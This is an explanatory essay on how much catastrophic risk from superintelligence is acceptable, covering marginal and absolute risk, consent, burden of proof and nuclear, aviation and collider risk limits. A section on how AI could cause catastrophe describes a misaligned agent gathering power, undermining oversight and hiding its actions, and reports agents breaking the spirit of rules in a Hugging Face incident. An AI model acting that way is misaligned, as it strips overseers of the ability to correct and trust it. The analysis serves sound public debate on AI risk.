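# How Much Catastrophic Risk to Accept Before Building Superintelligence, and How Geopolitical Competition Changes the Answer

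## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to. Some of their senior researchers think it could kill everyone. The two sides disagree about how small the chance of that has to be before anyone builds it.

One camp wants the risk to be negligible, meaning low enough to ignore in the decision, before anyone builds superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, is in this camp. *The Problem* (2024) sets out the view of MIRI's scientists that smarter-than-human AI will be "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it comes this decade.

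People on the other side have less in common. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, which makes the race with China a matter of survival for free countries. Some developers make the weaker claim that rivals will build it anyway, so their own restraint would change little. Others argue that if the public would rather have the benefits soon than wait for near-certainty of safety, experts have no right to set a stricter standard for them.

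Bostrom's surgery analogy supports taking the risk of building superintelligence even if there are no rivals. Someone persuaded only by the competitive argument, however, would stop if China verifiably stopped too. They also have to answer *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues that a US-China race would itself make humanity more likely to lose control of AI.

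The question has become practical because AI now does a good part of the work of building AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the best systems carry out research projects and are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. However, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, which Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, considers possible but very uncertain.

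### What the words mean

Writers on the subject usually separate superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rendall and colleagues define AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that, and it might follow AGI quickly.

The term gained a second, official meaning in the United States on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the order in full. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, including a program that suggests films. It also gave the president's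 science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. Usage is still inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on government websites, and California's governor has told state agencies to go on saying "artificial intelligence". The dispute over risk concerns the older and much narrower sense of the term.

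Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would be catastrophic, but it might not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in a way that people can no longer stop or reverse. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. Under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has a less strict definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it as referring to humans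 losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and an unreliable off switch would seem to be enough to meet it. Loss of control does not have to end in extinction, since people might live on but no longer decide anything important.

Three public estimates of AI risk are for different events, so they neither confirm nor contradict one another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Christiano's estimate is a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years.

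### How an AI system could cause a catastrophe

Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gives one of the plainer accounts of why an AI agent might seek power. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so the agent may learn to pursue something that accompanied reward in training but that nobody intended. Researchers call such an agent misaligned. More resources help with almost any unintended goal, and human correction gets in the way, so a capable agent has reason to gather power, undermine oversight and hide what it has done.

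While a misaligned agent is weak, people can catch it and retrain it. The danger grows with recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Christiano thinks algorithms could improve more within six months of fully automating this research than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the resulting AI is superintelligent and still misaligned, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

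Pachocki argues that good behavior in training may not carry over, because smarter systems end up in situations less and less like the ones they trained on, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of what they will do there. He calls this the fundamental challenge of alignment. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other rules. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, disputes that the agents acted of their own volition. That may well be right, but Christiano's account requires a system that is good at getting something other than what its makers wanted, not one with volition or consciousness. The incident is decent evidence for the early steps of his account but little evidence for the last, which depends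 on capabilities that no system yet has.

### How likely, how much is too much, and who decides

A risk estimate, or "p(doom)" in the field's slang, is how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. A risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe someone will accept. People often confuse the two, as if a high enough estimate settled what to do.

Two engineers can agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to build it. One compares it to an airliner. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, as Axios points out, and no regulator would let it take off. The other compares it, as Bostrom does, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose, for illustration, that the average person has 40 years left to live and a superintelligence that works would extend that to 200. Building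 it would then give each living person 0.9 × 200 = 180 expected years, compared with 40 without it. The first engineer will reply that this calculation gives no weight to people not yet born, and will ask why they shouldn't wait until the risk is 1% and then get the same benefit. No new fact about how AI systems behave would resolve this disagreement, because the engineers already agree on the 10%.

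People just as often agree on how much risk to accept but disagree about how large the risk is. Two people may both refuse to accept more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, yet disagree about whether to build superintelligence because one of them thinks the danger is mostly science fiction. Evidence could change their minds. So it helps to ask whether a dispute about AI risk is over the size of the risk or over how much risk is acceptable.

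The two sides also disagree about who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (post reproduced in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Surgical patients sign a consent form, but the eight billion people exposed to this risk have not agreed to it, and most of them have no say in what a company in San Francisco trains next. OpenAI stresses that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems, but in the company post that Fortune quoted, those people are OpenAI's own staff. Pachocki would prefer widely mandated safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

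Someone could consistently think that accepting a 1% risk would be good for humanity but that no board of directors has the right to make that decision. Someone else might trust elected governments to decide and still be appalled by what they choose.

### Whose risk: absolute and marginal

Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but says that Anthropic is trying its best. This doesn't necessarily mean that Hubinger would accept more risk than Coxon. A person can find the total risk intolerable and still believe that one careful company adds little to it, or even lowers it.

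Absolute risk is the total probability of catastrophe from someone building the system. Marginal risk is what one developer adds to the risk that others would create anyway. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the two can differ. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it won't. The first superintelligence built determines the outcome for the whole world. The chance that at least one developer succeeds in building it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and 90% of that is the chance of disaster, so the absolute risk is 89.3%. With only two developers, the chance that someone builds it is still 96%, and the risk of disaster is 86.4%. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore about 2.9 percentage points.

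The third developer's marginal risk is therefore 2.9 percentage points. Each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three points to the risk of a catastrophe that is probably coming anyway, but if all three stopped, the risk from them would be zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes worried developers who race anyway as stuck in this kind of collective action problem.

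The example is deliberately extreme. When the risks are small and independent, the marginal figures roughly add up to the absolute one. For example, ten developers who each add a 1% chance of catastrophe produce a total risk of a little under 10%. But the risks are probably not independent, because the developers all use similar technology. If one system is misaligned, the others likely are too, so each additional developer appears to add even less risk.

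Measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline, is reasonable for some purposes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that it is generally sensible to compare a model with a world in which a would-be attacker has no AI. GovAI worries about companies that compare themselves with their competitors instead, partly because nobody can easily check how good a rival's safeguards are. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they use. If five successive models each add one percentage point of risk over the one before, each release looks like a small step, but total risk rises by five points. Older safety-critical industries mostly avoid this, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), because they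 use criteria set in advance to judge the risk that remains after all safeguards.

People who demand negligible risk are talking about absolute risk, while people who argue that rivals will build superintelligence anyway are talking about marginal risk. In the three-developer example, both figures are correct even though they differ by a factor of 31.

### Risk per step and risk per year

Creating a superintelligence carries a one-off risk, while living without a safe one carries a yearly risk, from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the like, for as long as people wait. In its summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence 27* calls these "step risk" and "state risk".

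Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and ten years of safety research would halve it. If the yearly risk from everything else is 0.1%, waiting adds about 1% over the decade, for a total risk of 5.9%, so waiting is clearly better. If the yearly risk is 1%, the risk over the decade is 9.6% and the total is 14.1%, so building at once would be safer. Bostrom's book assumed the yearly risk was low compared with the risk of building superintelligence. The surgery comparison is persuasive in large part because it also counts ordinary deaths among the harms of waiting. Ageing and disease do not threaten humanity as a whole, but they will kill nearly everyone now alive unless something changes.

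AI itself contributes to both kinds of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) separates the hazard of using an existing model, which builds up month by month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. Amodei has argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Slowing down does not by itself change the hazard of training, and it adds months in which existing models can misbehave. It helps only if people use the extra time for safety research that works, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of such research provides.

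Monthly figures can also make a risk look smaller than it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1% a month. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which by Gan's formula is a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If two companies were at the cap and their risks were independent, the combined risk for the year would be about 21%.

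## Why demand near-zero risk?

Hardly anyone in the strict camp asks for a risk of exactly zero. The AI researcher Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants the probability of human extinction to be "infinitesimal". The blogger Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, wants it to be very low but "not zero". The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that nobody could live by a zero standard. Crossing a street could in principle set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Häggström still crosses streets, though he guesses that the chance of this is greater than 10⁻³⁰.

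The fact that nothing is free of risk doesn't refute supporters of a strict limit, but they still have to explain why the limit for superintelligence should be so much lower than the risks people accept from cars or surgery. They give several separate reasons, and not all of them support a very low number.

### Yudkowsky and Soares do not need a strict standard

The best-known opponents of building superintelligence are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think catastrophe is close to certain with present methods, so their case doesn't depend on a low risk tolerance. MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that such a capable system with the wrong goals would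 be lethal. It concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding.

Suppose, for illustration, that this means a 95% chance of extinction. Then almost any risk tolerance rules out building superintelligence. The average person in the surgery example has 40 years left without superintelligence, or 200 if it works, so building it yields 0.05 × 200 = 10 expected years instead of 40. This calculation ignores future generations and favors building about as much as any, but it still supports going ahead only if the risk is below 80%.

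People who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly disagree about the size of the risk. If new evidence lowered their estimate to 5%, Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't use their argument to decide whether 5% was still too high. Anyone who already estimates the risk at 5% or 10% and wants to refuse that risk needs a different argument.

### Nobody can learn from extinction

One argument for near-zero risk is that humanity can't learn to avoid extinction by trial and error. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential catastrophe is global and terminal. People learned to deal with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal by suffering them many times and correcting their mistakes. Because extinction would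 leave nobody to do this, the argument goes, humanity has to get it right the first time, so the acceptable risk must be far lower than for disasters that leave survivors.

Both premises are solid, but they don't settle how low the risk must be. Nobody recovers from a fatal car crash either, yet people still drive. The argument does rule out releasing a product, seeing what goes wrong and then fixing it, as software companies have long done, because that method fails if the first serious fault kills everyone.

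Developers can answer that they are still at the stage where mistakes are survivable. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents misbehaved, but nobody died and engineers learned from it. Häggström replies that nobody knows in advance which model will be the dangerous one, so the cautious assumption is that it is the current one. Taken literally, that would require extinction-level precautions for a chatbot slightly better than the last. The argument is strongest if capability could jump quickly, as Christiano expects once AI systems fully automate AI research, because developers might then go from safe systems to a fatal one with no survivable failures in between.

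Irreversibility also gives a reason to wait. A society that waits a year can still build superintelligence the next year, knowing more, while one that builds it badly can't go back. But waiting can cause permanent losses too. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could have saved some of them, delay is as final for them as extinction would be. Whether extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive depends on whether we also count the people who would have lived later.

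### Future generations

If future people count morally, a great many lives could be at stake. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ human beings at a time. He calculates that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concludes that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

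Suppose the future would last a billion years and every year is equally valuable. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then save, on average, 1% of the future's total value, which is as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) reaches a similar result without assuming that humans settle space. A passage from it, quoted in Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom's rule of thumb, as described in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

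The argument depends on counting people who may never exist. In 2003 Bostrom also considered an alternative "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who actually live. On that view speed matters as well as safety, because people now alive have to survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. His 2026 surgery comparison develops this point.

Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, and his first argument concerns cumulative risk. If humanity survives this century but faces a 10% risk of extinction in every later one, it can expect to last about ten more centuries, compared with the ten million in a billion-year future. Surviving the present danger is therefore worth far less than those estimates imply, unless later risks fall. Superintelligence might reduce those risks, but that would also be a reason to build it.

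Calculations of expected deaths can demand impractical caution when they include very large future populations. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or ten billion if 10¹⁶ future people are included. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives trillions of expected deaths, which, taken literally, would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street. Häggström gives the 8,000 figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

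Accepting all of Bostrom's premises does not require a near-zero limit on risk. In the earlier example, building now carries a 10% risk, and everything else carries a 0.1% yearly risk. If safety research keeps halving the first risk every ten years and a successful superintelligence would end the second, waiting helps for as long as research removes more risk in a year than the other dangers add. It stops helping after about 28 years, when the risk from building has fallen to 1.4%. If the other dangers are ten times smaller, the best time to build is after about 61 years, at a risk of 0.14%. Both delays are long, but neither risk is infinitesimal. The future-generations argument is therefore an argument for waiting, and the risk at which waiting should end depends on how well the research goes.

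Häggström has come to think that bringing future generations into the argument is impractical, since AI threatens to kill people who are alive now. He is right that eight billion deaths are bad enough. But leaving out future people weakens the case for demanding near-zero risk, because the benefits to people now alive then count for much more against the risk.

### Consent

Häggström's own paper opens with a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would of course refuse, but the driver at least asked. Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products might endanger.

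The formal argument is that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement. AI companies are doing this, so they should stop unless they can make the risk so small that no agreement is needed.

The taxi analogy is persuasive partly because the passengers have so little to gain. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death means losing 146 days of life on average, in exchange for five minutes. The family might well accept that risk if one of the relatives were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the bridge. Häggström grants that AI offers far more than five minutes, but he thinks the larger stakes call for even more restraint. That isn't obvious, because adding passengers multiplies the benefits as well as the deaths. His stronger argument is that the people put at risk haven't given permission.

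Permission from eight billion people is hard to define. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. Häggström reviews attempts to extend the idea to large engineering projects, including work by the philosopher Wong on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. If every affected person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead, and the technical progress behind modern wealth would stop. If people have no veto, the philosopher Hansson considers the term "informed consent" misleading, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical notion doesn't fit, and asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In August 2025, he saw neither well-informed voters nor elections of that kind.

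A rule based on collective consent can still allow ordinary technology. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, but the risk per trip is tiny, most pedestrians benefit from roads, and elected legislatures set the speed limits. Superintelligence might also benefit most people, and its developers would share the danger, but the risk is larger and there has been no public decision to accept it.

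Someone with a terminal illness might object that they didn't consent to a delay either. The usual answer is that failing to rescue a person is different from endangering one. This works for a company that chooses not to build superintelligence, but less well for a government that forbids others to build it, since a ban also overrides people who would gladly take the chance. So consent supports keeping the risk close to zero unless the public agrees to more, which it might.

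### Small risks add up

Even a public that had accepted a 1% risk would have reason to ask how often it would face one. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that if a large benefit justifies risking extinction once, a similar benefit will justify it again. Taking such risks repeatedly makes extinction nearly certain, which no benefit could justify. People must therefore refuse at some point, and since they could always postpone refusing until the next time, the essay concludes that they must refuse now.

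If humanity takes an independent 1% risk of extinction 100 times, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Häggström makes the same point about successive AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction by AI that a person would accept, and gave his own as 2%. If companies applied that limit to each release separately, and each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

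The essay's last step is too quick, though. Someone could accept a 1% risk now, 0.5% next time, and half as much each time after that, and the total would never reach 2%. The arithmetic supports only a limit on total risk, shared among all the occasions. Split evenly over 100 releases, a 1% limit would allow a risk of about 0.01% per release. That is strict, but it depends on a total that someone has to choose on other grounds.

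The 63% figure also holds only if each model's risk is independent of the others'. Suppose all 100 models rely on the same alignment method, and the 1% is the chance that this method has a fatal flaw. If the first model turns out safe, the others probably are too, and the total risk could stay close to 1%. The total risk is probably between 1% and 63%, because a method that works on weaker models may fail on stronger ones.

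The argument fails most clearly if superintelligence is a single transition after which risk falls. A comment on the essay points out that success could bring lasting safety, with no further draws from the urn. In that case humanity takes the 1% risk only once, while the risk from waiting accumulates. A 0.1% yearly risk from other causes also gives about a 63% chance of extinction over 1,000 years. The essay itself makes exceptions where AI would lower the overall risk of extinction, or where the alternative is a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent global tyranny.

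The same comment, however, describes extinction from anything other than AI as vanishingly unlikely for the foreseeable future, which would leave many decades for waiting. One success ends the danger only if it stops everyone else from building an unsafe system later. If each new generation of superintelligence has to be aligned afresh, each one brings a new risk. Accumulated risk is therefore a good argument against a long series of risky releases, but a much weaker one against a release that would be the last risky one.

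### Who has to prove what?

All of these calculations use risk figures that nobody can measure well, so it matters who has to produce the evidence. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy. The reasoning is that whoever creates a new danger owes others evidence that it is acceptable, and that AI developers have not provided this evidence and shouldn't go ahead until they do.

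The first atomic test, in July 1945, is a precedent for going ahead anyway. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, so it may not reflect exactly what they knew before the test. Häggström compares their report with the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources, and then called for further research. Atmospheric ignition turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

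The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, and the second is a form of the consent argument. The statement gives no number for an acceptable risk, though one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has proposed one elsewhere.

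By one later count it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the signatories include:

- the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and five Nobel laureates
- Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser
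- the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- Prince Harry and Meghan, and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti
- the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson

Soares also signed the statement, although he would have worded it differently. The institute published a poll alongside it. In March 2026, a broader Pro-Human AI Declaration repeated both conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

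The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign, although the institute's president writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (Tegmark, 2025) that he personally invited all of them. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Altman, Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman among the missing names, along with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Altman and Amodei had both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but didn't ask anyone to stop building AI.

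Some people who refused to sign gave their reasons. One commenter on Tegmark's post, who works at OpenAI, objects that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what separates work on it from work on AI in general, and expects a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. Another would accept the condition about safety but not the one about public support, because many good policies were unpopular at first. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose exchange with several signatories Mowshowitz reproduces, says he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. The phrase "until proven safe" worries him because he can't see how research could continue under such a rule. He also fears the powerful global body that might have to enforce it.

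A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asks whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, ever met both conditions. Probably very few did, and applying the conditions to every technology would have prevented many useful inventions. But hardly any of the developers warned that their technology might kill everyone. Tegmark compares the statement to drug regulation, under which companies can't sell a medicine until independent experts approve it. Russell describes the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

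The right limit on risk depends on how much harm delay would do. If waiting until the risk disappeared would do a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe, building now makes sense only when the risk is below 0.1%. If waiting would do a tenth as much harm, the limit is 10%. Bengio thinks the harm from waiting is modest because people might get a cure for cancer a bit later, which he prefers to gambling everyone's lives on getting it sooner. Someone who expects to die before the cure arrives will consider the harm greater.

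The comparison with medicines also fails because nobody can run a small trial of a superintelligence that might escape control, whereas a drug company can test its product on a few hundred volunteers and stop if they fall ill. Scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and from experiments on weaker systems. If such evidence can never be good enough, the statement amounts to a permanent ban. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, which defends a similar petition, grants that a ban might outlast the danger, as critics say happened with nuclear power, but argues that scientific consensus and public support would eventually end it. Mowshowitz, who signed the institute's statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, since never building it would also have serious downsides.

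## How low is "negligible"?

Most people who ask for negligible risk never say what probability they mean. Regulators in other dangerous industries have to specify one, because they decide whether a reactor may start up or an airliner may carry passengers. Their limits run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. But some of these are per person per year, some per site per year and some per flight hour, so the smallest number is not always the strictest limit.

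### Limits for one person or one aircraft

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, sorts risks into three bands. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) classes a risk to a member of the public as unacceptable if it exceeds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For workers, who have some choice about the risks they run, the limit is 1 in 1,000 per year. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and inspectors stop asking for improvements as long as the estimate is credible.

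Most nuclear work falls between those lines, where the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), an operator can turn down a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR has no formula for this, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most other British workplaces, valued preventing one death at about £1 million in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). On those figures, an operator might have to spend up to £10 million on a measure that would save one life on average.

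A risk of 1 in 10,000 is still not negligible. In ONR's terms, people tolerate such a risk because they want the benefits, and only while somebody keeps it under review and reduces it when possible. The figure closest to an official definition of "negligible" is 1 in a million per person per year, and even there the operator still has a legal duty to look for reasonable improvements. The lines are mostly guidance for inspectors. A plant above the upper line can keep running if its operator has no practicable way to cut the risk quickly but has a clear plan to cut it later.

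In the United States and the European Union, aviation regulators require each system failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in official guidance as about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They based this figure on accident records. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate. A passenger on a ten-hour flight therefore runs roughly a 1 in a million risk of a fatal system failure, which is as much as ONR finds broadly acceptable for a whole year.

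### When many people could die at once

Suppose superintelligence carried a 1 in a million risk of extinction each year. Every person alive would then have a 1 in a million yearly chance of dying from it, which is broadly acceptable by ONR's standard for individuals. By the same standard, the risk would become unacceptable only above 1 in 10,000 per year. Limits on individual risk are the same whether many people die separately or one disaster kills everybody, so regulators have additional limits for accidents with many victims.

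They often draw these limits as a curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, which CER, formerly Ireland's energy regulator, defines as the cumulative frequency of N or more deaths. The acceptable frequency falls as the possible number of deaths rises (Nicholls, 2020). For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, including later deaths from radiation, ONR considers a total risk above 1 in 100,000 per year for each site unacceptable, and one below 1 in 10 million per year broadly acceptable.

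Regulators disagree about how steeply the curve should fall. The simplest rule is that an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which keeps the expected number of deaths constant. The Netherlands has used a steeper rule, which requires such an accident to be a hundred times rarer. In a chart for a waste plant, Hong Kong EPD, the city's environment department, shows the usual acceptable and unacceptable zones. But the city's risk guidelines also make any accident that could kill more than 1,000 people unacceptable unless its frequency is below about 1 in a billion per year.

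Nobody drew these curves with human extinction in mind, but they are easy to extend. Under the simplest rule, ONR's upper figure for 100 deaths implies a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion per year for killing all 8.2 billion people, and the lower figure implies about 1 in 800 trillion. These limits are for a single site, and a country with thousands of dangerous sites accepts a much larger total risk. The extended curve shows only that a regulator who took the death toll seriously would set a stricter limit than 1 in a million.

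### Bombs and colliders

Physicists have twice had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the world. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946) examined whether nitrogen nuclei in hot air could fuse and release energy faster than the air radiated it away, which would make the burning spread. It found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even if nitrogen was far more reactive than anyone expected. At the temperature where the margin was smallest, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much.

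The report argues that the catastrophe can't happen if the physics is right, without estimating a probability or setting an acceptable one. ONR still allows this kind of argument for large releases of radioactivity. An operator can show either that a sequence of failures is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

In 1959, *The American Weekly* published an interview by the novelist Pearl Buck with Arthur Compton, who had run the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly less. This would be a one-off risk for the whole project. Some later accounts give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

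The "three in a million" figure is poor evidence of what the project's leaders would have accepted. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such chance. In Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), he and Robert Oppenheimer agree in 1942 on a stricter rule, that nobody should make the bombs unless the calculations show firmly that they can't explode the air or the sea.

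The name is still used, though. In 2025 Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. Tegmark estimated it at about 90%. The constant is only an estimate of the risk, so somebody would still have to choose a limit to compare it with.

Particle colliders raised the question again in 1999. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State was about to start, and some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the rest of the Earth into the same kind of matter. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that known physics all but ruled this out. They also used astronomical evidence, as did a second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz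 at the European laboratory CERN. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. Dar and colleagues calculated from such evidence that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2004) objected that this is less reassuring than it sounds. With the six billion people then alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from Busza and colleagues means up to 60,000. Few people would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent argued that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if future generations count for nothing. This happens to be close to the lower end of the extended British curve.

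The bounds were upper limits, so the real risk could have been zero, and Busza and colleagues relied mainly on their theoretical arguments. But Kent is right that "below 2 in 100 million" was the limit the astronomical data could support. Nobody had decided beforehand that this was low enough. When CERN reviewed its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the physicists could point out that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 such experimental programmes. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment.

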